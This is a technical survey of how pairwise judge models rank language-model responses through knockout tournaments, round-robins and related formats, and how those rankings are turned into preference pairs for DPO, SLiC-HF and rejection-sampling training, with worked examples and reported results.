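PairRM is a small judge that many developers have used for this purpose. It comes from LLM-Blender, a 2023 system for choosing among the outputs of different language models. According to a copy of the model card hosted by AlphaNeural, PairRM reads an instruction and two candidate responses side by side and scores each one. The scores are relative to the opponent, so a response's score can change from match to match. To rank more than two candidates, a developer still has to choose a schedule of matches and combine the results.

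The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* also accepts exactly two responses and can't declare a tie. To rank larger pools, the paper uses either a round-robin with Elo ratings or a knockout with random pairings. It tests both on mathematics problems with eight candidate solutions each. The table shows how often the selected solution was correct.

| Scheme | Comparisons | 7B judge | 7B, majority of 8 votes | 32B judge | 32B, majority of 8 votes |
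|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Round-robin, Elo | 28 | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

The round-robin was ahead in all four cases, but by at most 0.3 points, and it needed four times as many comparisons as the knockout. The only goal here was to select a winner, and several of the eight solutions must often have been correct, so a knockout could eliminate one good candidate and still return another.

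For reinforcement learning, the developers wanted a rating for every response, and tried to save calls by matching each of eight responses with four random opponents. That makes 32 matches, more than the 28 in a full round-robin, so sampling four opponents saves calls only in larger pools. If each response's opponents are drawn independently, some pairs meet twice, and the matches cover only about 23 of the 28 pairs on average.

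The same judge can label preference pairs directly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on pairs labelled by the 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 18.3 to 55.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions. With labels from GPT-4o, it reached 51.9, though the confidence intervals for 55.4 and 51.9 overlap.

### Knockout

In a knockout tournament, every comparison eliminates one candidate, so finding a winner among N candidates takes exactly N − 1 comparisons. If each round pairs off as many of the remaining candidates as possible, there are ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds. Eight candidates need seven comparisons in three rounds, and 64 need 63 comparisons in six rounds, while a round-robin of 64 needs 2,016. Pukdee and colleagues understate the number of comparisons by giving the number of rounds instead, and *Joint Consistency* (2026) overstates it as on the order of N log N.

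A knockout tournament uses fewer judge calls than a round-robin, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best response. Suppose the judge picks the better response 75% of the time, independently on each call. The best of eight responses must win three matches in a row, so its probability of winning the tournament is 0.75³, or about 0.42. Taking the majority of three judgments per match raises the accuracy of each match to 0.84 and the probability that the best response wins the tournament to 0.60. That takes 21 calls, still fewer than a round-robin. With five judgments per match, or 35 calls, the probability is 0.72.

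Extra votes help only if their errors are independent. A judge running at temperature 0 would normally repeat the same verdict, and a judge that misunderstands a response will probably do so every time.

The shape of the bracket also affects how often the best response wins. A simple program might keep a running champion and compare it with each new candidate. This also takes seven comparisons, but an early response has to win up to seven of them. With 75% accuracy and a random order, the best response wins with probability 0.34, compared with 0.42 in a balanced bracket. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves for a special case that playing one match per round is the worst format for the strongest player, and conjectures that this holds in general.

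*Pairwise RM* (2025) uses a knockout tournament to choose among solutions to mathematics problems. Its judge, trained on 443,000 comparisons labelled by the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, assesses the correctness of two solutions together. The paper reports significant improvements over conventional reward models on two mathematics benchmarks, including a relative improvement of 40% to 60% on the harder half of the problems. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 60%, so the figure alone doesn't show how many more problems the method solved.

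### What the theory guarantees

*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) analyses a knockout that repeats each comparison often enough to control the error. With high probability, the knockout finds a candidate that no other beats by more than a chosen tolerance ε. The number of comparisons grows only in proportion to N, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But the number also grows with 1/ε², so a tolerance of five percentage points contributes a factor of 400, which means far more comparisons than most developers would run on a pool of eight.

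This guarantee requires orderly preferences. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, lists two assumptions of this kind. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if X tends to beat Y and Y tends to beat Z, then X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, X's advantage over Z is at most the sum of X's advantage over Y and Y's advantage over Z. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy both assumptions, but the cycle above violates the first.

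Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, consider tasks where each response is either correct or incorrect. They make two assumptions about the problem at hand. The model writes a correct response with probability at least p, which must be above zero. And for every pair of a correct and an incorrect response, the judge picks the correct one with probability at least q, which must be above one half. If the judge votes K times on each pair, independently, then

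P(knockout returns an incorrect response) ≤ (1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(q − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct response. The second term bounds the chance that a correct response loses on the way to the final. With p = 0.3, q = 0.75 and N = 8, the first term is 0.058. The second term is above 1 until K reaches 9 and falls to 0.02 only at K = 40, which would take 280 comparisons.

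A second theorem covers a fixed number of votes and gives more useful figures. If a share s of the candidates in one round is correct, a match between two of them has a correct winner in two cases. Either both are correct, with probability s², or exactly one is correct and the judge picks it, with probability 2s(1 − s)q. Adding these gives the share in the next round:

s + (2q − 1) · s(1 − s)

With q = 0.75 and a single vote per match, the share of correct responses rises from 0.3 to 0.41, 0.53 and 0.65 over three rounds. A knockout of eight responses therefore returns a correct one 65% of the time, and a knockout of 64 does so 92% of the time. These figures are higher than the earlier 0.42 because any correct response will do, and a pool of eight contains 2.4 of them on average.

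The assumption about the judge has to hold for every pair, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. It fails if the judge usually prefers even one persuasive wrong answer to a correct one, and further votes would only make that mistake more certain.

Their second algorithm, a league, is more tolerant. It compares each candidate with K randomly chosen opponents and picks the one with the highest average win rate. The theorem requires that the model sometimes write a correct response whose average win rate is higher than that of every incorrect response, by at least a gap Δ. A correct response can therefore lose consistently to one particular wrong answer, as long as it does well enough against the rest. If p_s is the probability of writing such a strong correct response, then

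P(league returns an incorrect response) ≤ (1 − p_s)^N + 2N · e^(−KΔ²/8) + 2N · e^(−(N − 1)Δ²/8)

The bound is uninformative for small pools. With eight candidates, the last term alone is above 6 even if Δ has its largest possible value of 1. With Δ = 0.2, that term falls below 0.05 only at about 2,300 candidates. The useful result is how the league's assumption differs from the knockout's. A league can tolerate some systematic errors that would eliminate a good candidate from a knockout, but it can't tolerate a wrong answer that beats nearly every other candidate. Neither assumption implies the other, so there are also problems on which only the knockout has a guarantee.

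### Seeding and other formats

In a knockout with a random draw, the two best responses can meet in the first round. Seeding uses a preliminary ranking to keep them apart, usually by pairing the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. The eight responses scored earlier range from A at 2.1 to H at −1.4. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each result, A wins a properly seeded bracket with probability 0.51. That probability falls to 0.39 if the first round pairs A with B, C with D, E with F and G with H. A developer doesn't know the true order, so the seeds have to come from extra comparisons or from a ranker that uses less compute.

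Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared five formats while training an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips with map and search tools:

- The anchor format generates one response at temperature 0 and compares every other response with it. This takes N − 1 comparisons but gives little information about how two of the other responses would compare with each other.
- The seeded knockout ranks the pool with the anchor format and then plays a knockout with those seeds, for 2N − 2 comparisons.
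- Double elimination removes a response only after its second loss. It also takes about 2N − 2 comparisons, and here it began from a random draw.
- A Swiss tournament eliminates nobody. It plays about log₂ N rounds, pairing responses with equal records, and breaks ties by how many matches each response's opponents won.
- The round-robin compares every pair.

The judge read each pair in both orders, so each comparison took two calls. With N = 8, the trained models had the following win rates against a fixed set of reference answers, averaged over five kinds of travel task. The last column leaves out one of the five, searching for nearby places.

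| Format | Comparisons, N = 8 | Comparisons, N = 64 | Mean win rate | Mean without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 2,016 | 32.9% | 24.5% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 126 | 32.5% | 23.2% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 126 | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Swiss | 12 | 192 | 28.3% | 24.6% |
| Anchor | 7 | 63 | 27.8% | 24.4% |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout nearly matches a round-robin with a fraction of the computation. The average win rates support this, but almost all the difference between formats comes from the search task, where win rates ranged from 41.3% to 69.9%. On the other four tasks, the formats were within 1.4 points of each other and the seeded knockout came last. Each task had only 50 test questions, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. It also gives no result for an unseeded knockout, so the value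 of seeding is untested.

The experiment also used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. Its training algorithm converted all eight ranks into evenly spaced rewards, so mistakes in the middle of the ranking affected the model. A developer who wants one chosen and one rejected response needs only two of the ranks to be right.

Another experiment suggests how large the missing spread could be. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research reports, rewarding each of eight attempts with the points it earned in repeated knockout tournaments against the others. They varied the number of tournaments per prompt and scored the reports after each of two passes through the training data.

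| Reward | Comparisons | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |

Three knockouts gave the best result after the first pass and the worst after the second. Nothing about the number three explains this, so differences of several points between single runs are probably due to chance. If so, the results don't show that any of these schedules is better than another, and the ArenaRL means are just as close together. The single-run results also weaken the case for comparing responses rather than scoring them separately, because the best method based on separate scores reached 50.7 after the second pass, level with the round-robin.

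In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose opponents as results come in. Their system trains a model on problems with checkable answers and calls the judge only when all eight attempts at a problem are correct or all are incorrect, because correctness can't rank them in those cases. The judge compares each new attempt with the current best, median and worst. The first attempt has no opponent, the second has one and the third has two, so a group of eight needs at most 1 + 2 + 3 × 5 = 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 in a full round-robin. At N = 64, the same rule would need at most 186 instead of 2,016.

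Win rates would be misleading under this schedule because the leading attempts are matched against every new attempt, while others are in only a few matches. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model to the match results. They penalize large scores so that an attempt that won all of its few matches does not receive an extreme score.

Training with live opponents gave an average score of 53.9 across six benchmarks, compared with 53.5 for a full round-robin and 51.3 for a judge that scored each attempt separately. Live opponents did better than the round-robin on four benchmarks and worse on two, with differences of up to 4.4 points on competition exams of 30 questions each. This is good evidence that 18 well-chosen comparisons can replace the round-robin's 28, but not that they produce a better ranking.

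## The training pairs a knockout tournament yields

A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven comparisons to find a winner. Each comparison also yields a preference pair, so keeping them all gives seven training pairs per prompt with no further calls to the judge.

### Direct and implied pairs

In this example, the first round pairs the eight responses scored earlier, from A at 2.1 down to H at −1.4, as A–E, B–F, C–G and D–H. If the better response always wins, the second round is A–C and B–D, and the final is A–B. The last column shows the probability that a judge following the Bradley–Terry formula picks the better response in each match.

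| Round | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Probability of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | E | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 1 | B | F | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 1 | C | G | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 1 | D | H | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 2 | A | C | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 2 | B | D | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A | B | 0.4 | 0.60 |

These seven pairs are direct, because the judge compared the two responses in each. If "beats" is transitive, five more follow. A beat C and C beat G, so A should also be better than G. By the same reasoning, A should be better than D, F and H, and B should be better than H. These implied pairs bring the total to 12.

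The winner of a match ranks above the loser and every candidate already ranked below the loser, so a match in round k adds 2^(k−1) pairs. Round k has N/2^k matches, so each round adds N/2 pairs, and the log₂ N rounds yield (N/2) · log₂ N pairs in total. With 64 candidates, the total is 192 pairs, of which 63 come directly from matches.

Strong responses appear more often than weak ones. A and B are each in three of the seven direct pairs, C and D are each in two, and the other four responses are each in one. With the implied pairs included, A is in seven of the 12 pairs and is the chosen response in all seven.

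Later pairs are also closer in quality. The margins in the example shrink quickly because this draw keeps A and B apart until the final. In a random draw, they shrink more slowly. If the judge makes no mistakes, each finalist is the best of four randomly drawn responses, so the best-of-N formulas give the averages. The last column assumes scores that follow a bell curve.

| Round | Mean quantile of chosen | Mean quantile of rejected | Mean margin (standard deviations) |
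|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The response that loses the final is, on average, better than the one that wins a first-round match. A model trained on pairs from the whole tournament therefore learns from cases where a good response is rejected in favour of a slightly better one. These cases are less common among first-round pairs.

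A judge gets close matches wrong more often, but a correct label on a close match is more informative. In a Bradley–Terry model, one label gives p(1 − p) of information about the difference between two scores, where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.24 for A and B but only 0.08 for D and H, because there was little doubt about which of those two would win.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, treat the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem, with responses as points and comparisons as lines between them. They prove that with a fixed number of labels, the choice of comparisons affects how good the DPO-trained policy can be. A knockout connects all eight responses with seven lines, the fewest possible. The first round alone leaves four separate pairs, which don't show whether a response in one pair is better than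 a response in another.

### What one wrong verdict does

Suppose the judge wrongly prefers E to A in the first round and gets every other match right. C then beats E, B beats D, and B beats C in the final. Only one of the seven direct pairs is wrong, but two implied pairs are wrong as well. C is placed above A because it beat E, and B is placed above A because it beat C. Three of the 12 pairs therefore reject A, the best response in the pool, and none choose it. If the judge's only mistake were instead to prefer B to A in the final, just one of the 12 pairs would be wrong.

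Implied pairs are, on average, at least as accurate as directly judged ones. If the judge is right 75% of the time on every pair, independently, and the draw is random, the five implied pairs are right about 77% of the time. The winner of several matches is probably strong, which makes up for the extra steps in the inference. But implied pairs reuse the same seven verdicts, so one wrong verdict can make several pairs wrong. Twelve pairs from one tournament therefore average out the judge's mistakes less well than 12 separate comparisons would.

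That calculation assumes the responses have a true order and that the judge's errors are random. A judge whose preferences form cycles will sometimes contradict an implied pair when it compares the two responses directly. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, such chains of verdicts turned into cycles 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

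Removing verdicts that change with the order of presentation seems to reduce cycles. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), at most 1.7% of triples contained a cycle after this filtering. A cyclic triple contains three chains that each imply a pair, while an ordinary triple contains only one, so 1.7% of triples would produce about 5% of implied pairs. The true rate could be a few points higher because the filter left few triples to count.

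*Back to Blackwell* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that its judges' preferences frequently contained a cycle when the pool of responses from one 7-billion-parameter model was large enough. The two results are compatible because a pool contains many triples. Eight responses form 56, and if each triple had an independent 1.7% chance of being cyclic, 62% of pools would contain at least one cycle.

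The rule for doubtful matches also has to change when the matches become training data. Guan and Du let their judge answer "no preference", because two solutions can be equally right or equally wrong. They toss a coin when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. This is a reasonable way to decide which solution advances, but a training pair labelled that way is noise, and so is any implied pair that depends on it.

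### SLiC-HF

The practice of training on every match comes from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*. SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration, a training method that predates DPO and has a simpler loss on each pair:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected))

The loss is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ nats, so pairs that the policy already separates by that margin have no further effect. A second term trains the policy to imitate a good response, which keeps it from drifting. Unlike DPO, the method doesn't need a frozen reference copy of the policy.

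Zhao and colleagues sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post from a 770-million-parameter policy. They trained two 11-billion-parameter rankers, a pairwise judge and a scoring model, on the same human comparisons. The scoring model's score for a summary was the probability it assigned to the word "Good". The pairwise judge was used to run a knockout tournament, which yields m − 1 pairs from m candidates, or seven pairs per post.

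The judge agreed with people on 73.23% of held-out comparisons, and the scoring model agreed with them on 71.34%. The advantage of comparing responses directly can be larger for prompted judges, whose scores often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that had given two responses the same score picked the better one 78.5% of the time when it compared them directly.

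The trained policies then had the following win rates against summaries written by people, with the pairwise judge deciding each comparison.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary fine-tuning | 44.96% |
| Further fine-tuning on the scoring model's top summary | 63.24% |
| Further fine-tuning on the tournament winner | 65.43% |
| SLiC on pairs from the scoring model | 82.42% |
| SLiC on the tournament's pairs | 86.21% |

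The jump from 65.43% to 86.21% suggests that the losing summaries carry a lot of useful information. The last step, from 82.42% to 86.21%, is harder to interpret. The judge that produced the tournament pairs also did the grading, so a policy that had learned the judge's quirks would score well. The two sets of pairs were also built differently, since Zhao and colleagues drew the scoring model's pairs from its ranking without running a tournament. The gap also fell from 3.8 points to 2.0 when the top-ranked summary replaced the human-written one in the imitation term.

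Human judgments supported the method more strongly. In a test on 100 posts, people chose the tournament-trained policy's summary 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and the fine-tuned models' summaries 5% each. In separate comparisons with the 6-billion-parameter policy that Stiennon and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, people preferred the tournament-trained policy 66% of the time. They preferred the policy trained with the scoring model 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. This is the best evidence that the tournament route was better, although it is indirect. Length explains some of the preference over the Stiennon policy, since the summaries had grown from about 24 words to 37, compared with that policy's 33. Among summaries of similar length, both policies did about as well as the Stiennon policy.

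Enlarging the tournament from eight summaries per post to 64 raised the judge's win rate only slightly, from 86.21% to 86.41%, and lengthened the summaries by another two and a half words.

### Statistical rejection sampling

Later in 2023, Liu and colleagues asked which responses should enter the tournament. They argued that because DPO estimates the optimal policy from labelled pairs, it should train on pairs drawn from that policy. The optimal policy isn't available before training, but its formula is known, so their method, RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization), uses rejection sampling to approximate draws from it.

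The optimal policy, which is the target here, makes a response exp(r/β)/Z times as likely as the base distribution does. This factor is largest for the response with the highest reward, r_max. Rejection sampling accepts each draw with a probability equal to its own factor divided by the largest one. Z cancels, leaving

P(accept y) = exp((r(y) − r_max) / β)

A response reaches the training set only if the base policy produces it and the test accepts it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the target, which is the base probability times exp(r/β), up to a constant.

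The true r_max is unknown, so the algorithm uses the highest score in the pool. It tests each candidate against a random number between 0 and 1, moves the accepted ones out of the pool, recomputes r_max from those that remain, and goes round again until it has enough. The top remaining candidate always passes, so every round accepts at least one. For the eight responses above, the acceptance probabilities in the first round are:

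| β | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

As β grows, the algorithm moves from keeping only the top-scoring candidates towards keeping a random subset. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of trust in the reward model, to be set low if the model is accurate and higher otherwise. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, kept eight, and tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. A value of 0.5 gave the highest win rate, but they measured win rate with the reward model itself, so the result is weak evidence of how far to trust that model.

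The proof that accepted responses follow the target distribution holds only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates the match is approximate, and because the algorithm removes each accepted response from the pool, later picks come only from the remaining candidates.

DPO uses the same β in its loss and in the optimal policy. Liu and colleagues use a separate constant in the loss and found that 0.05 worked best, a tenth of the β they used for sampling. Their method needs more judge calls than SLiC-HF. It uses 63 comparisons with a baseline to score the pool, then four more to label the eight accepted responses in pairs. They report that sampling and ranking took under 10% of total training time.

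Random acceptance is still used. *Ada-RS* (2026), which trains a model to decide when a question needs extended reasoning, applies the acceptance test to whole pairs of responses before DPO.

### First-round pairs against the whole tournament

Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how much a tournament's later rounds contribute. They trained the same 770-million-parameter policy on Reddit summaries, using pairs from either the first round alone (N/2 per prompt) or all N − 1 matches. The responses were eight unfiltered samples, eight that rejection sampling had kept out of 64, or all 64 samples. Both measures count wins against human-written summaries. The proxy win rate comes from the pairwise judge that labelled the pairs, and the separate rating comes from PaLM 2-L, a larger language model that was not used in training.

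| Responses | Matches used | Pairs per prompt | Proxy win rate | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 unfiltered | First round | 4 | 88.63% | 68.51% |
| 8 unfiltered | All | 7 | 90.69% | 68.57% |
| 8 from rejection sampling | First round | 4 | 92.37% | 71.86% |
| 8 from rejection sampling | All | 7 | 93.35% | 71.69% |
| 64 unfiltered | First round | 32 | 88.91% | 68.84% |
| 64 unfiltered | All | 63 | 91.14% | 71.08% |

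Training on pairs from the whole tournament, rather than only the first round, raised the proxy win rate by one to two points in all three comparisons. The separate judge's rating rose clearly only with 64 unfiltered samples, from 68.84% to 71.08%. The other two changes, +0.06 and −0.17 points, are too small to be meaningful. Elsewhere in the paper, the policy trained on first-round pairs from eight unfiltered samples has the same proxy win rate, but the separate judge's rating is 69.02%, half a point higher than in this comparison.

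The gain at 64 responses is unlikely to come from the number of pairs, even though the whole tournament has nearly twice as many as its first round. In the same table, going from four first-round pairs to 32 multiplied the data by eight but raised the separate rating by only 0.33 points. Four pairs of responses from rejection sampling also did slightly better than all 63 matches of the large tournament.

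A better explanation is that both methods bring strong responses into the comparisons. The first round of a tournament pairs responses at random, however large the pool. But 7 of the 63 matches in the large tournament come from its last three rounds, where every response has already won at least three times. A pool of eight has no such matches. Rejection sampling puts strong responses into the first round, which would explain why a tournament added nothing afterwards. The experiment can't confirm this, because the number of pairs and the strength of the responses rose together. Training on 32 of the 63 tournament matches, chosen at random, would have separated the effect of quantity from the effect of strength.

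Human raters compared only policies trained on first-round pairs or on the original human comparisons, so nobody has checked the tournament-trained policies against people's preferences. On summaries, the raters picked the policy trained with rejection sampling 48% of the time, the one trained on the original human comparisons 21%, and the one trained on unfiltered samples 10%. Both the proxy and the separate judge had ranked the last two in the opposite order, which is a reason for caution about both automatic measures.

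The result also comes from a small 2023 policy. Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment with an 11-billion-parameter policy, but they left out the whole-tournament pairs. Rejection sampling still beat unfiltered samples, by 0.4 points on summaries and 3.5 on dialogue according to the separate judge. No later work seems to have repeated the comparison on a current model.

Newer studies of related questions disagree about how much the choice of pairs matters. In experiments on film reviews and assistant dialogue, Han and colleagues found that their designs consistently needed fewer labels than common rules for choosing pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selection rules for DPO on fresh samples with a fixed labelling budget, and its title states the opposite conclusion.

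Taking many pairs from each prompt may not help. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a sonnet-writing model did not improve when trained on 325 pairs built from 65 prompts, but improved slightly with one pair per prompt. The extra pairs mostly repeated the same prompts with slightly different rejected text. The differences were under 0.3 points on a 100-point measure of text overlap, so they are weak evidence about tournaments on large prompt sets.

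### Tournaments between models

A tournament can include answers from more than one policy. *T-pro 2.0* (Stoianov, Taranets and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter Russian-language model whose reward model was trained on tournaments between answers from different language models. Each model wrote one answer per instruction, and a judge from outside the tournament decided the matches. Because a large model's answer would usually beat a small model's for obvious reasons, the bracket paired small models with small ones and reasoning models with each other, so that the reward model would have to learn fine distinctions.

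The developers ran the judge on each match with the responses in both orders and dropped any pair on which its two verdicts disagreed. They then added the implied pairs, which gives the (N/2) · log₂ N total above if no pairs are dropped.

Adding implied pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score from 0.533 to 0.587 on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers the right response. All five reported categories improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the Focus category, which started unusually low and rose from 0.324 to 0.453. The judge was Qwen3-235B, which the developers found to favour longer answers regardless of quality. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and no implied pairs, the reward model scored 0.756 on Focus and 0.581 in total, so changing the judge raised the total almost as much as adding the pairs did.

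It is not obvious why implied pairs should help a reward model, since they contain no new judgments. A model that gives each response a single score, and ranks A above C and C above G, already ranks A above G. But implied pairs do change the mix of easy and hard comparisons. In the eight-response example, the average margin is 1.4 for direct pairs and 2.5 for implied ones. Grouping similar models in the bracket had removed most of the easy comparisons, and the implied pairs may have restored some of them. The larger number of training examples is another possible cause, which the experiment did not rule out.

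The developers also tested the full 32-billion-parameter reward model on the task it would later perform. A language model wrote eight answers to each of a set of difficult Russian instructions, and each reward model picked its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A separate evaluation then measured how often the picked answers beat a baseline. A reward model that can tell good answers from bad should produce a wide gap between the win rates of its highest- and lowest-scoring picks.

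| Reward model | Best of 8 | Worst of 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 2.0, 32B | 92.69 | 70.48 | 22.21 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 89.05 | 74.35 | 14.70 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 90.49 | 77.31 | 13.18 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 87.37 | 78.47 | 8.90 |
| Nemotron Multilingual, 70B | 85.93 | 84.91 | 1.02 |

The Nemotron model hardly distinguished its best pick from its worst, although it scored about the same as the others on the translated RewardBench 2. Accuracy on fixed pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model ranks answers from a single policy. Most of the T-pro model's lead comes from its choice of worst answers, which won 3.9 points less often than any other model's. Its best answers won 2.2 points more often than those of the nearest rival. The test can't show whether the tournament caused this lead, because the five reward models also differ in size, training data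 and language.

*T-pro 2.0* trains the policy itself with DPO on best-and-worst pairs instead of tournament pairs. It samples 16 responses to each of 100,000 instructions, scores them with the new reward model, and pairs the best and worst of each pool. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same rule with four responses and a judge that scores them one at a time. The next Russian model in the T-pro series, T-Bank's *T-pro-it-2.1*, uses online reinforcement learning instead of DPO for this stage.

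## Which two responses to pair

A ranked pool of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and most developers train on only one. DPO uses only the selected pairs, so the pairing rule determines which differences between responses can influence the policy.

### Four pairing rules

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compare three rules in *RS-DPO*. Best-vs-worst, the usual rule, chooses the highest-scoring response and rejects the lowest. Best-vs-random pairs the highest-scoring response with a random other response from the pool. Their own method, RS-DPO, keeps every pair with a large enough score gap. It divides the gap by a temperature, applies the logistic function and compares the result with a threshold η. With a temperature of 1 and η = 0.9, the two scores must differ by more than log 9, or about 2.2.

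A fourth rule, from Xiao and colleagues, uses fixed points of the score distribution. Let μ be the mean score of the pool and σ its standard deviation, rather than the logistic function as before. A developer might choose the response nearest μ + σ and reject the one nearest μ − σ. For the eight responses scored earlier, from A at 2.1 to H at −1.4, μ is 0.55 and σ is 1.10.

| Rule | Pairs (chosen, rejected) | Margin |
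|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-worst | (A, H) | 3.5 |
| Best-vs-random | A with any one of B to H | 0.4 to 3.5, averaging 1.8 |
| All pairs with a gap above 2.2 | (A, G), (A, H), (B, G), (B, H), (C, H), (D, H) | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Nearest μ + σ over nearest μ − σ | (B, G) | 2.3 |

Moving the fixed points out to μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ selects A and H here, the same pair as best-vs-worst. The two rules differ only in pools larger than this one.

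The number of pairs from the gap rule depends on how much the scores vary. At η = 0.9, a pool whose scores all lie within 2.2 of each other gives no pairs, so prompts whose responses vary widely in score dominate the training set. Lowering η to 0.8 would admit 13 pairs from the example. *Ada-RS* replaces the fixed threshold with the random acceptance test from rejection sampling, applied to gaps instead of scores. With β = 1, the test always keeps the pair (A, H), but keeps (A, G) 45% of the time and (A, B) 4.5% of the time.

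Khaki and colleagues tested their rules on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4 judging the results. The gap rule did best, followed by best-vs-worst. Training on best-vs-random pairs lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, one of the two benchmarks. They suggest that a random choice sometimes rejects a good response, which makes the training signal noisy. In the example, best-vs-random would pair A with B or C two times in seven, with a margin below 1.

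The gap rule's lead is harder to explain because the rule also produced more data. It can keep many of the 120 possible pairs among sixteen responses, while the other two rules give one pair per prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead came from better pairs and how much from having more of them.

### When a larger pool makes worse pairs

Xiao and colleagues found that best-vs-worst pairing doesn't improve as N grows, even though a larger pool contains better responses at the top and worse ones at the bottom. They trained four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after ordinary fine-tuning, and the released instruct versions of both families. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions against reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference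 for long answers.

Training on pairs of the best and worst responses raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 23.75% to 45.23% with five samples per prompt and 46.88% with 20, but only to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. As the number of samples grew from five to 200, the fine-tuned Llama model's results fluctuated without a clear gain, the fine-tuned Mistral model got worse, and the Mistral instruct model improved slightly before declining.

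To find out which part of the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained all four models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a chosen response at μ + 2σ with a rejected response at μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.18%, about three points above the best-vs-worst baseline, which used only five samples. Best-vs-worst scored 43.11% on the larger pool, about five points below the μ ± 2σ pairing on the same pool. Pairing two good responses that were close together, at μ + 2σ and μ + σ, gave only 34.63%, still almost 11 points better than no training.

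They repeated 11 of the pair types with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows the length-controlled win rates.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| μ − σ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| μ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| μ + σ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42% | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that rejecting at μ − 2σ is the key to good results. In the first column, though, any rejected response between μ − 2σ and μ worked about equally well, and performance fell off sharply on either side. A win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the differences of less than a point within that range mean little. In the second column, the win rate does fall steadily as the rejected response improves, by about four points between μ − 2σ and μ.

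The win rate drops surprisingly abruptly when the rejected response comes from the very bottom of the score range. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3% lie below μ − 2σ, so the response nearest that point is about ninth from the bottom of 400. Rejecting that response instead of the lowest-scoring one raised the win rate by seven points. Moving the rejected response up nearly 200 more places, to the mean, changed the win rate by less than one point.

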